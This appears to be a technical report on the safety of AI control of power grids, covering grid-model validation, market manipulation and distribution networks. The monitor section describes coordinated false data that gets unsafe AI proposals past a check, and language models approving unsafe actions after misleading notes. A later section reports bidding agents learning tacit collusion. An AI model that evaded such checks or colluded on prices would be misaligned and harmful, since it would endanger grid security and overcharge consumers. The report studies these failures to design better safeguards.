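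For a safety check, the dangerous case is the reverse of this example. Suppose the true flows are 160, 110 and 50 MW but the readings are 130, 110 and 20 MW. A monitor would calculate that A is producing 150 MW and approve the dispatch as N-1 secure. A is actually producing 210 MW, and losing A–C would send all of it down A–B, which can carry only 150 MW.

### The stale model of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The joint task force that investigated it found that the regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, had no working state estimator for most of the afternoon.

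Shortly after noon, the estimator's solution had a large mismatch because the model still included a line in Indiana that had tripped. An analyst turned off the estimator's automatic runs to fix the problem, corrected the line's status, and had a good solution by about 1 pm, but he forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. Staff noticed at about 2:40 pm. By then a line in Ohio had also tripped, but the model still showed it in service, so the estimator failed again. It returned to full automatic operation at 4:04 pm, about two minutes before the final cascade began.

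The error was in the model's list of lines in service, not in the power flow equations. An error like this can look just like a faulty meter. If line A–B in the example tripped and the model still listed it as in service, the meters would correctly read 150, 90 and 0 MW, but the model would treat those readings as conflicting by 60 MW.

The residual test worked at noon, but the human procedure that followed failed. An AI system's runtime monitor would therefore need an expiry time for each state estimate, after which the backup takes over. The backup would also need a way to operate without a current estimate.

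### The western outage of 1996

The grid model's equations and parameters were wrong for the outage of 10 August 1996, which split the grid of western North America into four islands and cut off 7.49 million customers. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reconstructed the outage by simulation in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*.

At 15:42:37, a heavily loaded 500,000-volt line in the Pacific Northwest sagged towards a tree and tripped. Five minutes later, two parallel lines failed, and faulty protection began to disconnect the 13 generators in use at the McNary hydroelectric plant. Power started to swing between regions, and the swings grew until the main lines between Oregon and California disconnected at 15:48:52.

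Kosterev and his co-authors first ran the same sequence of events on the standard model, which the region's utilities had assembled from their own data. The simulated grid stayed stable and the swings died away. Voltage did not sink as it had in reality, and after the loss of the McNary generators, frequency fell only 60 per cent as far as it had in the recordings. A verifier might well have found a valid Lyapunov function for this model and certified the grid as stable when it was about to collapse.

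The engineers had to make five changes before the simulation matched the recordings:

- They modelled the controls of the direct-current link to California in detail. The standard model kept its power constant, but the real link began to swing and made the oscillation worse.
- They added the automatic signals that raised output at three hydroelectric plants, which put more load on lines that were already stressed.
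- They removed the speed controls of large steam turbines, because in practice many such units don't raise output straight after a drop in frequency.
- They represented how plants on the lower Columbia River actually controlled voltage, including some that gave little support.
- They replaced some of the simplified demand with electric motors, such as those in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

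The table compares the recorded oscillation with the corrected model. Negative damping means that the swings grow.

| Stage | Recorded | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillation | 0.266 Hz, 0% damping | 0.247 Hz, 0% damping |
| After the hydroelectric plants raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the grid split | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

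The corrected model matched the real grid well, but it still slightly underestimated how fast the oscillation grew. At the real damping of −7.62 per cent, each swing is about 1.62 times as large as the one before. At the simulated damping of −6.35 per cent, it is about 1.49 times as large. After five swings, the real oscillation would be about 11 times its original size and the simulated one about 7 times.

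The match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers chose the changes after seeing the recordings. They altered the demand last, because the simulated grid still had too much damping. Kosterev later warned in *System Model Validation* (2013) that engineers can tune a demand model to reproduce past events, but that it predicts future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail". Models also go out of date. Allen and Kosterev point out in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (2013) that small discrepancies in individual components add up until they matter.

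After the outage, the western grid's coordinating body required power plants to undergo baseline tests and update them every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015).

### Solar plants that tripped only in reality

On 16 August 2016, faults caused by the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California led solar plants that were not on the failed lines to cut their output by about 1,200 MW. In a report on this event and a similar one in 2017, Sandia, a US national laboratory, says that many inverters briefly stopped supplying current when voltage was disturbed. The western grid's models left this behaviour out, so planning studies had been too optimistic.

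Texas had a similar event on 9 May 2021. A component failed at a gas power station near Odessa, and protection cleared the fault within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second. The power station lost 192 MW. Solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW and wind farms lost 36 MW, although the fault had not disconnected any of them. On 4 June 2022, the Texas grid lost 2,555 MW after another fault near Odessa, and 1,711 MW of that was solar.

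NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) examines why studies had not predicted the first event. It lists nine causes of solar plants tripping in this and earlier events. Phasor simulation can accurately represent only one of them. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation can represent eight, but only if the plant's model includes the relevant protection. Most of the affected solar plants had EMT models, but the grid operator, ERCOT, had not discovered the tripping when it tested the models' quality. The manufacturers had permanently programmed some of the trip limits into the inverters and apparently left them out of the models. Many owners did not know their plants had tripped until ERCOT asked them.

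NERC has since compared models with plants more systematically. NERC (2025) counts ten large disturbances since 2016 that unexpectedly cut the output of inverter-based plants by nearly 15,000 MW in total. NERC also asked owners for the settings installed at their plants. For 150 plants, it checked these settings against the owner's submitted model file and against the model that planners use for the whole interconnected grid. The table gives the share that matched.

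| Setting | Plant and owner's file | Owner's file and grid-wide model | Plant and grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Low frequency at which response starts | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| High frequency at which response starts | 40% | 70% | 33% |
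| Low voltage at which ride-through mode starts | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| High voltage at which ride-through mode starts | 52% | 66% | 37% |

For most settings, the owner's file differs from the plant more often than the grid-wide model differs from the file. Better data handling by planners would therefore fix only part of the problem. The percentages do not show how large the differences were, and some may be too small to matter. The "plant" column also relies on reports from owners, who often lacked the settings and needed help from manufacturers.

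NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) adds that NERC's studies could not reproduce how the grid and the plants behaved during these events. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026) summarises a report on four more disturbances, in the western grid in 2024. The causes were again mainly settings, including some that a firmware update had reset, and most of the equipment could have ridden through the faults.

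The pattern may repeat on the demand side with data centres. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) tells grid companies to act on its recommendations for large computing loads before receiving their first request to connect one.

### Validation standards

North American rules distinguish model verification from model validation. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) describes verification as reviewing design and settings documents to confirm that a model represents the equipment, and validation as comparing simulation results with measurements. Verification can find a wrong relay setting before any fault occurs, if the documents are right. Validation doesn't depend on the documents, but it needs a disturbance strong enough for the setting to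 affect how the equipment responds.

Two standards used to cover models of individual plants, MOD-026-1 for generators' voltage controls and MOD-027-1 for their frequency response. The models were generally checked every ten years. The order replaces both standards with MOD-026-2, which extends the process to inverter-based plants. Owners must also supply EMT models of these plants.

MOD-033-3 covers models of the whole system. At least once every 24 months, planners must compare a power flow simulation with the grid's actual behaviour, and a dynamic simulation with a real local event.

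Neither requirement sets a single numerical test of agreement between model and grid. FERC describes the standards as "objective-based", which lets each company choose an approach that suits its system. In 1999, Kosterev and his co-authors listed what should match, including damping, average voltages and the behaviour of the direct-current link, but they set no tolerances either. A verifier needs numerical tolerances, although engineers can work with judgements.

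According to NERC slides by Quint, people in the industry told NERC that model quality tests are not supposed to check accuracy. He argues that this encourages developers to submit models that "look good" but don't match the equipment, and he reports cases in which the mismatch was intentional.

Older plants remain a gap because their owners do not have to supply an EMT model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six regional grid operators objected that planners would then have to find models for equipment they cannot inspect. NERC answered that owners could build their own models only through expensive tests that would deliberately stress the plant and might endanger the grid. It suggested using generic models based on similar plants instead, and FERC accepted this. Generic models are reasonable for planning but a poor basis for a proof, because the errors at Odessa lay in details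 specific to each product. In February 2026, ERCOT reported that NERC was still drafting the next standards, which cover how to carry out planning and operational studies.

In Great Britain, the Grid Code requires the owner of a new power station to give NESO simulation models and support them with test results from the plant. NESO also compares its own frequency model with recorded events, as it did for the trips in March 2025.

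### From mismatch to an error bound

A proof can allow for model error if somebody supplies a sound bound on it, meaning one that the real error never exceeds. Xia gives a simple form for voltage. Let y be the reading at some point, Δ the change that the model predicts from a proposed action, e the largest possible meter error and η the largest possible error in the predicted change. If the monitor approves the action only when

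y + Δ ≤ Vmax − e − η

then the voltage afterwards cannot exceed Vmax. With a limit of 1.05 per unit, a meter accurate to 0.004 and a prediction accurate to 0.002, the monitor would approve actions only up to 1.044. The result holds even if the state estimate is wrong, because y comes from a separate meter, but it covers only places that have such a meter.

The inequality is easy to prove, but it is hard to justify a value for η. One option is the largest error seen. In the three-bus example, suppose engineers have compared predicted and actual flows after past line failures, and the worst error was 6 MW. The operator could then hold A at 144 MW instead of 150, which would cost an extra £240 an hour. If the next failure is exchangeable with the past n, the chance that its error is larger than all of theirs is at most 1/(n + 1). At the minimum rate in MOD-033-3, ten comparisons take 20 years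 and leave a chance of up to 9 per cent. Reducing it to one in 10,000 would take 9,999 comparisons. Planners can compare far more often than the minimum, but they can't make large faults happen more often, and the software at power plants changes in the meantime.

Another option is to bound each parameter and have the verifier check the whole range. If the reactance of line A–C could be up to 10 per cent above or below its recorded value, the line carries between 126 and 134 MW under the secure dispatch, instead of exactly 130. The N-1 result does not change, because all of A's output must take the other route once A–C has failed. This approach suits quantities that an engineer can measure, such as reactances and line ratings.

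Protection settings are harder because a small error in one, such as a voltage threshold, may change nothing or may disconnect an entire plant. As in the Iberian case, a verifier would have to assume the worst about any plant with an unconfirmed setting. If it trusted the grid-wide low-voltage setting only where it matched the plant's own, it would have to assume the worst about 73 per cent of the plants NERC surveyed. Paying engineers to visit the plants and record their settings would probably be cheaper than holding reserve against so many possible losses, and it would improve the grid's security with or without an AI system.

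Neither option works if the model leaves out a mechanism. Before 1996, the standard model of the direct-current link had no equation that allowed its power to swing, so no range of parameter values would have covered the link's behaviour.

### What a monitor can notice

A runtime monitor can catch errors that affect the grid's behaviour before any harm occurs. Residuals, the differences between measured and estimated values, can reveal a failed meter or a line with the wrong status. Growing oscillations can show that a model is wrong to predict stability. In 1996, by 15:48:05, recordings showed 15 seconds of oscillation with almost no damping, while the standard model predicted that it would die away. The grid split 47 seconds later. An automatic backup might have had time to act, provided that its design did not rely on the same model.

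A monitor is much less useful if it relies on the same evidence as the AI system it checks. Xia tested this with 1,654 simulated requests to increase solar output on a local network, deliberately chosen to be close to the voltage limit. When the solar plants' readings contained coordinated false data, a check that used the AC equations and the usual residual tests approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests. A check based on independent meters approved 3.1 per cent, but also rejected 22 per cent of the safe ones. Checking the voltage limit directly against the independent readings worked better than feeding them into the state estimator. When both methods rejected the same share of safe requests, the direct check approved 8 per cent of unsafe requests and the estimator approved 32 per cent. False data designed to defeat the direct check raised its figure to 20 per cent. The simulations covered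 only one test network, but they are good evidence that agreement between an AI system and its monitor may do little to show that a request is safe.

Wrong records cause similar problems even without an attacker. Xia cites TwinGridShield, an earlier safety check for language models, whose rate of unsafe approvals rose to 30 per cent when the line ratings in its model were 20 per cent too high. In Xia's own tests, Claude models often compared the estimate with independent meters unprompted, but a misleading note or a wrong record still led them to approve unsafe actions. The enforced check blocked nearly all of these actions.

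Xia's monitor can check for wrong records by first making a quarter or half of the proposed change and comparing the measured effect with the prediction. A constant meter error cancels out, because only the change in the reading matters. This check works for voltage in normal conditions, where a small step is harmless.

No such step can show how a solar plant will react to a short circuit, so settings like those at Odessa stay hidden until a fault occurs. The best available test is to observe how plants respond to faults that occur on their own. Small faults are common, and FERC has told NERC to require recorders at inverter-based plants so that planners can compare each plant's response with its model. If a plant trips unexpectedly, a verifier could stop trusting the plant's model until the owner explains why. If the plant rides through, the recording confirms the model only for faults no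 more severe than that one.

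## Strategic bidding and market manipulation

A model with correct physics can still mispredict a grid because firms choose some of its inputs. Companies give the dispatcher their prices, availability and technical limits, and they know how dispatch works and can profit from influencing it. If the operator changes its dispatch rule, traders may change their bids the same day, even though the power flow equations stay the same.

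### Prices and declared limits in the three-bus example

In the N-1 secure dispatch, A produces 150 MW and B produces 90 MW. Suppose A's owner has already sold the town all 240 MW, so the control room has to move 90 MW of production from A to B. If both owners bid their true costs, A pays back the £20 per MWh it saves on fuel and B charges £60. The move then costs 90 × (60 − 20) = £3,600 an hour.

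If A's owner demands £100 per MWh to reduce output, the operator has to accept because no other generator can relieve the constraint. The same move then costs 90 × (60 + 100) = £14,400. B's owner is in an equally strong position and could charge £600 instead of £60. The line flows are the same in every case, and a solver would report an optimality gap of zero each time because this is the cheapest secure dispatch at the submitted prices.

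Owners can also misstate technical limits. Suppose the town needs 240 MW for one hour and then, for three hours, 140 MW, which A could supply alone. B can run at 50 MW and stop after an hour, but its owner declares a minimum run time of four hours. The operator has to buy 50 MW from B at £60 for three extra hours instead of from A at £20, which wastes £6,000. The solver treats the minimum run time as a constraint and can't distinguish an engineering limit from a commercial choice.

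### Enron's congestion schemes

In 2000, California's system operator paid traders to schedule power against the flow on congested lines, because such schedules should relieve the congestion. Traders at the energy company Enron exploited this with a scheme they called Death Star. They scheduled power against the congested flow and then back to its starting point over lines outside the operator's territory. The net transfer at every point was zero, so the schedules didn't change the flow on any line, but Enron still collected the payment.

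In another scheme, Load Shift, the traders overstated demand in one part of the state and understated it in another. The schedules then showed congestion that Enron could be paid to relieve. In a December 2000 memo, lawyers for Enron put the profit from Load Shift at about $30 million that year.

Three Enron traders later pleaded guilty to federal charges. In 2005 the company agreed to a settlement nominally worth $1.52 billion, but because it was bankrupt, most of this was a claim on its remaining assets.

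A verifier whose model included the neighbouring networks could have detected Death Star, because its scheduled transfers cancelled out. Load Shift would have been harder to detect, since a false demand schedule can look like an honest forecasting error.

### Ofgem's cases

Ofgem relies mainly on three rules:

- The Transmission Constraint Licence Condition (TCLC) forbids generators to charge excessive prices for reducing output when the network is congested.
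- The Inflexible Offers Licence Condition covers plants that must stay off for more than 60 minutes before restarting. According to Ofgem's *Inflexible Offers Licence Condition* (2023), they may not obtain an excessive benefit after cancelling planned output within the operational day.
- REMIT, a regulation on wholesale energy markets that Britain inherited from the EU, prohibits market manipulation, including false or misleading signals about supply.

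The largest TCLC payment came from the Beatrice offshore wind farm in northern Scotland, which admitted charging too much for reducing its output. The BBC's *Wind farm operators agree to pay £33m for excessive charging* reports that the company called the breach "wholly unintentional". Ofgem's *Notice of penalty* records a penalty against another generator, EP SHB, for its prices between October 2019 and May 2021. New Power's *SSE Generation to pay £10M redress for exploiting network constraints* describes a similar case at a pumped-storage plant.

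The REMIT cases concern false technical limits. According to Ofgem's *EDF Energy (Thermal Generation) Limited agrees to pay £6 million*, EDF inflated the minimum output of its West Burton B gas station from September 2017 to March 2020, so the grid operator often had to buy more energy than it needed. The Carrington gas station also inflated its minimum output, and sometimes its minimum run time. Both companies said they had expected this to lower costs by spreading fixed costs over more energy. Slides published by ERRA (2022) give Ofgem's view that declared limits must reflect the plant's technical characteristics, and that commercial preferences belong in prices. CMS's *REMIT Update* describes InterGen's 2020 fine as a record, and Energy Trading Regulation's *EDF Energy Thermal Generation agrees to pay £6 million* gives the amount of that fine.

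| Company or plant | Rule | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterGen | REMIT | £37.2m | Energy Trading Regulation |
| Beatrice wind farm | TCLC | £33.14m | Ofgem |
| EP SHB | TCLC | £23.63m | Ofgem |
| SSE, Foyers pumped storage | TCLC | £9.78m (proposed) | New Power |
| Drax | TCLC | £6.12m | Ofgem |
| Carrington | REMIT and Grid Code | £6m | Ofgem |
| EDF, West Burton B | REMIT and Grid Code | £6m | Ofgem |
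| Dorenell wind farm | TCLC | £5.53m | Ofgem |

The five TCLC cases add up to £78.2 million over several years, about 2.5 per cent of the cost of balancing in 2025–26 alone. The total includes only cases that Ofgem detected and pursued, so it doesn't measure how much strategic bidding costs consumers.

### The expensive day that broke no rule

On 8 January 2025, cold weather, little wind and faults on cables to the continent left Britain with little spare capacity. Before the operational day began at 5 am, the operators of two gas plants had told NESO that the plants would run in the morning and stop at about 1 pm. NESO needed them for the evening peak and paid between £2,900 and £5,750 per MWh to keep them running. These two plants and a third received just over £19 million of the £20 million that NESO spent that day in the balancing mechanism. The daily average in 2024 was £4.6 million.

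Ofgem (2025) found no breach, because the Inflexible Offers Licence Condition covers only plans cancelled after the operational day begins. It also agreed that NESO had met the security standard's reserve requirements. A verifier that checked the dispatch against those requirements would have correctly approved it, even though the day cost more than four times the average.

The licence condition reduced the behaviour it targeted. Ofgem compared winter days when the forecast margin of spare capacity fell below 5 GW, before and after the condition took effect in October 2023. The last row is calculated from Ofgem's counts.

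| | Winter 2022–23 | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a tight margin | 51 | 23 | 30 |
| Paid to inflexible plants that cancelled during the day | £23m | under £3m | under £3m |
| Paid to plants that had chosen earlier not to run | £87m | £14m | £36m |
| Gas units that had chosen earlier not to run, per tight day | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Plants that cancelled during the day also earned about 80 per cent less per MWh above their fuel and carbon costs. Ofgem estimates that this saved £17 million over two winters. It found no clear evidence that firms had switched to withdrawing the day before, but could not rule it out. The rise to 4.2 units per tight day adds to the suspicion that they had, though it comes from a single winter.

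A precise rule like this is easy to write into a formal specification, but also easy to get around, because firms know where its limits are. The TCLC is vaguer. Ofgem's *TCLC guidance* (2024) says that each assessment depends on the circumstances and that the methods and evidence may vary. This makes the condition harder for firms to evade, but it also means a verifier can't check a price against it.

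The same tension appears in Ofgem's April 2026 letter on inside information, which REMIT requires firms to publish. Regulation Tomorrow's *Ofgem publication of inside information under REMIT Article 4* (2026) reports Ofgem's concern that the way firms apply a 100 MW threshold may be harming transparency. The letter itself, *Publication of inside information under REMIT Article 4* (2026), says that whether information would significantly affect prices "requires careful judgement" and may depend on market conditions.

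### Is a predictable dispatcher easier to game?

Anyone who knows a dispatcher's rule can run a copy of it and test bids before submitting them. Suppose a battery at C could replace B's output at £150 per MWh. If the dispatcher always chooses the cheapest secure option, the owner of B can raise B's price from £60 to £149 without losing a sale. If an engineer sometimes chose the battery for other reasons, the owner might bid lower.

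Uncertainty does make aggressive bidding risky. On 22 January 2025, the operators of many gas plants copied the strategy that had paid well two weeks earlier. Supply margins improved during the day, and these plants earned considerably less than those whose output had been sold in advance. But the operators had misjudged the supply of electricity, which would be just as uncertain with a verified dispatcher.

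The runtime check could itself create an incentive to manipulate the market. Suppose the backup controller holds A at 120 MW instead of 150 MW for extra safety. B then sells 30 MW more whenever the backup is in charge, so B's owner would profit from making late changes to its plans that cause the monitor to reject the main controller's proposals.

But published rules also make some kinds of gaming easier to detect. If plant B declares a minimum output of 120 MW when the true figure is 90 MW, the secure dispatch costs £9,600 an hour instead of £8,400. With a fixed rule, a regulator can rerun the day with the correct figure and show that the false one added £1,200 an hour. When people make the decisions, nobody can be sure what they would have done with the right data. The regulator still needs independent evidence of the plant's true minimum, and a rerun can't show whether a truthful firm's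 price is excessive.

Keeping an algorithm secret offers little protection. The plant operators that profited on 8 January didn't need to see one to know that NESO would need them that evening. Publishing a rule also lets regulators and outside researchers look for loopholes before firms exploit them. But redesigning rules is slow. Ofgem introduced its condition after two expensive winters and published its review two years later.

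### Agents that learn to bid

Firms increasingly experiment with bidding software that learns from experience. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) tested whether such agents might learn tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without an agreement. Four generators with a combined capacity of 157 MW competed on a seven-bus network. In each round, each agent chose how steeply its asking price rose with output. A solver then found the cheapest dispatch under the DC model and set a price at each bus. Each agent saw these prices and its own output and profit, but not its rivals' bids.

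Agents trained for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 scenarios, which combined three levels of demand, three sets of generating costs, and a network with or without line limits. Without line limits, prices were generally only modestly above what they would have been if everyone had bid their true costs. With limits, they were substantially higher, especially when demand was high and the generators' costs were similar. The difference between the two networks makes sense, because demand never exceeded 96 MW and any three generators could have met it if the lines had allowed.

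High prices alone do not prove collusion, so the researchers ran three further tests on the three scenarios that looked most informative:

- They forced one agent to maximise its immediate profit. In both low-demand scenarios, rivals cut their prices, which hurt the deviating agent, and then returned to their earlier strategies.
- They retrained the agents with almost no memory or concern for future profit. Bids did not fall consistently, but the punishment in the low-demand scenarios disappeared.
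- They let the agents take turns choosing the most profitable immediate response. In the low-demand scenarios, profits rose at first and then generally fell below those under the learned strategies.

The medium-demand scenario passed none of the tests, and the researchers attribute its high prices to network limits.

The retraining test is weaker evidence than the other two. The researchers expected retraining to lower prices and profits, but it did not do so reliably. They counted the lack of punishment for deviations as support, but the agents could barely remember a deviation, so they could hardly have punished one.

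The design also favours high prices. Each agent's bids started at its true cost and could only go up, so any mistake in learning pushed prices above the competitive level. The network came from an earlier study that designed it to allow strong collusion. During training, the part of the software that evaluated each agent's choices could use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not share.

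Demand, costs and line limits never changed within a scenario, whereas a real market changes every half-hour. At one round per half-hour, 100,000 rounds would take 5.7 years, and the agents would bid at random for the first 83 days. A firm could train its software in a simulator instead, but it would have to guess how its rivals behave. Britain's balancing mechanism also pays each firm its own bid price, and it publishes rivals' bids, which would make deviations easier to spot. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence, which seems right.

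### What holds whatever participants bid

Let d be the technical data that firms declare, S(d) the set of dispatches that are secure according to those data, and bᵢ the price bid by generator i. The dispatcher chooses the dispatch u in S(d) that minimises Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ. To prove security, the verifier only has to show that u is in S(d), a condition that does not include prices. The guarantee therefore holds for any set of bids, including those of colluding agents.

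The safety guarantee still holds when declarations are false if every dispatch in S(d), the set that is secure under the declared data d, is also secure under the true data. A generator that overstates its minimum output or run time only reduces the operator's options, which raises costs without making an approved dispatch unsafe. But if firms withhold enough capacity, S(d) may be empty, leaving the operator with no secure dispatch to choose.

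Overstated capability is more dangerous, because the verifier may approve a dispatch that the plants can't deliver. According to City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions*, a Bloomberg analysis found that 40 of 121 wind projects had overstated their output by 10 per cent on average, adding about £51 million to bills since 2018. Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules* puts Beatrice's overstatement at 6 to 10 per cent, although the wind farm's payment to Ofgem was for its prices.

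Suppose a wind farm that can produce 100 MW notifies NESO that it will produce 110, and NESO tells it to drop to 60. NESO pays for a reduction of 50 MW and gets 40. If NESO has bought 50 MW elsewhere to replace it, supply still matches demand, but NESO has paid for 10 MW of reduction that never happened. If NESO had let the farm run freely, the grid would have been 10 MW short. A runtime check on the farm's actual output could then catch the error, and reserve could cover the shortfall.

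No proof about S(d) limits what consumers pay or shows that the price is fair. Even an optimality gap of zero does not show what the cost would have been if the bids had been honest.

### Remedies and their costs

A price cap guarantees only a loose upper limit on cost. With a cap of £600 per MWh, the operator knows that B's 90 MW will cost at most £54,000 an hour, ten times its true cost. Some US market operators use a more selective rule. They test whether the grid can do without a supplier and, if it can't, replace that supplier's offer with an estimate of its costs. A verifier could run this test by removing B and checking whether any secure dispatch remains, but somebody would still have to estimate B's costs.

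Strict limits may also discourage companies from making useful plants available. Ofgem argues that occasional high prices during real shortages help companies recover fixed costs and attract investment. In 2023 it decided not to extend its condition to plans made the day before, partly because companies might have less reason to bring plants back quickly from repairs. The third plant on 8 January had cut short a planned outage to run for £600 per MWh.

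In theory, an operator can make honest bidding each firm's best strategy. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism does this by paying each generator the amount its presence saves everyone else. Without B, the operator would have to leave 90 MW of the town's demand unmet to satisfy the N-1 rule. At the earlier value of £20,000 per MWh, B's presence saves £1.8 million an hour. The mechanism would pay B that amount for electricity that costs £5,400 to produce. Firms could also still gain by coordinating their bids.

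NESO has considered more modest changes. According to Osborne Clarke's *Energy and Energy Transition*, NESO asked the industry about requiring firms' final notifications to match what they have sold, and about making firms bid separately for each generating unit. Separate bids would make individual plants' behaviour easier to see, but NESO acknowledges that they may add complexity and cost.

An operator can also plan for the worst that participants might do, just as robust optimisation plans for the worst forecast errors. In the three-bus example, the operator would assume that B's owner might refuse to run it at any acceptable price, and would contract for 90 MW from a battery at C. B's owner could then ask no more than the battery's price, but customers would pay for the battery even on days when B's price was reasonable.

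## Distribution networks and small devices

The town at C has so far been treated as a single load, but its homes and businesses get their electricity through a distribution network of lower-voltage lines and cables. In Britain, regional companies run these networks, not NESO. The solar panels, batteries, electric cars and heat pumps connected to them are called distributed energy resources. SAGEflex, the Oxford pilot that ARIA funded, is about controlling these devices.

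### Three phases and high resistance

Grids carry alternating current on three sets of wires, called phases, whose voltages are a third of a cycle apart. On the transmission grid the three carry almost equal power, so a model can treat them as one. Most British homes connect to a single phase, so a street may have far more solar panels on one phase than on the others. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) explains that this unbalance overheats motors, wastes power and drives current through the neutral wire, which carries almost none when the phases are equal.

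Local cables also have a high resistance compared with their reactance. Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025), in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, give the relation between the voltages at the two ends of a line:

Vₙ² − Vₘ² = 2(RP + XQ) − (R² + X²)I²

Here P and Q flow from n to m, I is the current, R the resistance and X the reactance. The last term is small. Dropping it and dividing by Vₙ + Vₘ, which is about 2V, gives

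ΔV ≈ (RP + XQ)/V

Suppose 30 homes, ten on each phase, are at the end of a cable with a resistance of 0.1 ohms and a reactance of 0.025 ohms per phase. Each home exports 3 kW of solar power. If the substation holds 240 volts, the voltage at the homes is 0.1 × 30,000/240 = 12.5 volts higher, or 252.5 volts, which is just under the British maximum of 253.

The DC approximation, which ignores resistance, would predict no rise. Absorbing reactive power is the usual remedy for high voltage, but with these values 1 kVAr offsets only a quarter of the rise from 1 kW of solar. Cancelling the whole rise would take 120 kVAr on each phase and quadruple the current in the cable.

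Unbalance makes the rise larger. If the neutral wire has the same resistance as the others, the rise on phase 1 is

R(2I₁ − I₂/2 − I₃/2)

where I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the currents that the three phases export. Now suppose 14 of the homes are on phase 1 and eight on each of the others. The currents are 175, 100 and 100 amps, and the rise on phase 1 is 25 volts, twice as much as before. If the company's records still show ten homes on each phase, its model will predict 252.5 volts when the real figure is 265.

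Such errors are common, and local networks have few sensors to reveal them. In the 123-bus test network that Xia built, the operator measured power flows at only four switches and relied on forecasts of each home's demand, which had a typical error of 30 per cent. The usual data checks caught gross errors in the records, such as a wrong switch position, but missed a single home listed on the wrong phase. The devices also change constantly as people buy cars, switch tariffs or go on holiday.

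### One number for many devices

A virtual power plant combines many small devices so that a system operator can treat them as one power station. But their combined power doesn't show where they are. Suppose the plant's operator promises 30 kW from six 5 kW batteries on the example street, and the other homes neither import nor export.

| Location of the six batteries | Voltage rise | Highest voltage |
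|---|---|---|
| Far end, two on each phase | 4.2 V | 244.2 V |
| Far end, all on one phase | 25 V | 265 V |
| A fifth of the way along, all on one phase | 5 V | 245 V |

NESO would receive the same 30 kW each time, but the second arrangement breaks the voltage limit.

A company that combines devices could instead report every total it can safely deliver. Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026), in *GradMAP*, point out that these totals are hard to calculate accurately because they depend on uncertain demand, each device's behaviour and the AC equations of the local network. A neural network can learn to predict which requests the network company would accept. The one in *A Physics Informed Learning Augmented Framework for Grid-Aware P2P Energy Trading* (2026) explains 98.5 per cent of the variation in accepted power, but a good average fit does not limit the error in any one case.

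Another solution is an operating envelope, a range of imports and exports that the network company sets for each customer for a period such as half an hour. The customer or the virtual power plant may do anything within the range. In South Australia, SA Power Networks has offered new solar customers an export limit that varies between 1.5 and 10 kW, as an alternative to a fixed limit of 1.5 kW. A fixed limit has to suit the worst hour of the year, so it wastes capacity in most other hours.

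Suppose five of the ten homes on each phase of the example street have solar panels and the other five use 0.5 kW each. Each phase can export 31.2 kW before the voltage reaches 253 volts, so each solar home could export 6.7 kW. If the other five homes used 2 kW each, the limit would rise to 8.2 kW.

These limits are safe only if all three phases export equally. If the solar homes on phases 2 and 3 export nothing, the current from phase 1 returns through the neutral wire and raises the voltage further. With the neighbours using 0.5 kW, the limit that is safe whether or not the other solar homes export is 3.4 kW, about half the first figure. A network company that wants a guarantee therefore has to give up a lot of solar export or find out more about the power flows on each phase.

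### SAGEflex and GradMAP

SAGEflex aims to make multi-agent reinforcement learning safe enough for companies to use. This method gives each home or device its own learned controller, called an agent. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* announces plans for rigorous safety specifications, a curriculum of test problems and a software platform for comparing controllers. According to PSAL Oxford, the problems were to vary in scale and complexity, and the platform was to support ARIA's gatekeeper approach.

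The university says that dispatching millions of small devices centrally is infeasible because it needs too much computation and communication. That claim may be too strong, since the voltage on a street depends mostly on the part of the network that serves it, and a company could control each part separately. *Self-Supervised Learning for Soft-Constrained AC-OPF in Multiphase Distribution Systems* (2026) trains one neural network to set all the devices on a three-phase network. But a central controller still needs up-to-date information from every home.

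GradMAP, the project's main published method, needs no communication after training. Every 15 minutes, a small neural network in each home sets how much power its device should use or supply. The network has eight inputs, including the time, the electricity price, the state of the device and the voltage at the home.

Training takes place on one computer, which simulates all the homes together. After each batch of simulated days, it adjusts the agents to reduce

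cost + λ × (voltage violations)

along with similar penalties for other limits. The weight λ grows for as long as violations continue, so the agents gradually learn to pay more to avoid them.

To make these adjustments, the computer must know how each home's power affects every voltage. The voltages v solve an equation of the form v = Φ(v, s), where s is the power at each home. Differentiating both sides gives

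(I − ∂Φ/∂v) dv/ds = ∂Φ/∂s

where I is the identity matrix. The computer can get the effects it needs from this linear system without retracing every step of the power flow calculation. GradMAP then uses each result for up to 80 small adjustments, with a penalty that keeps the agents' actions close to those for which it was calculated. This makes training three to five times faster than the best competing method.

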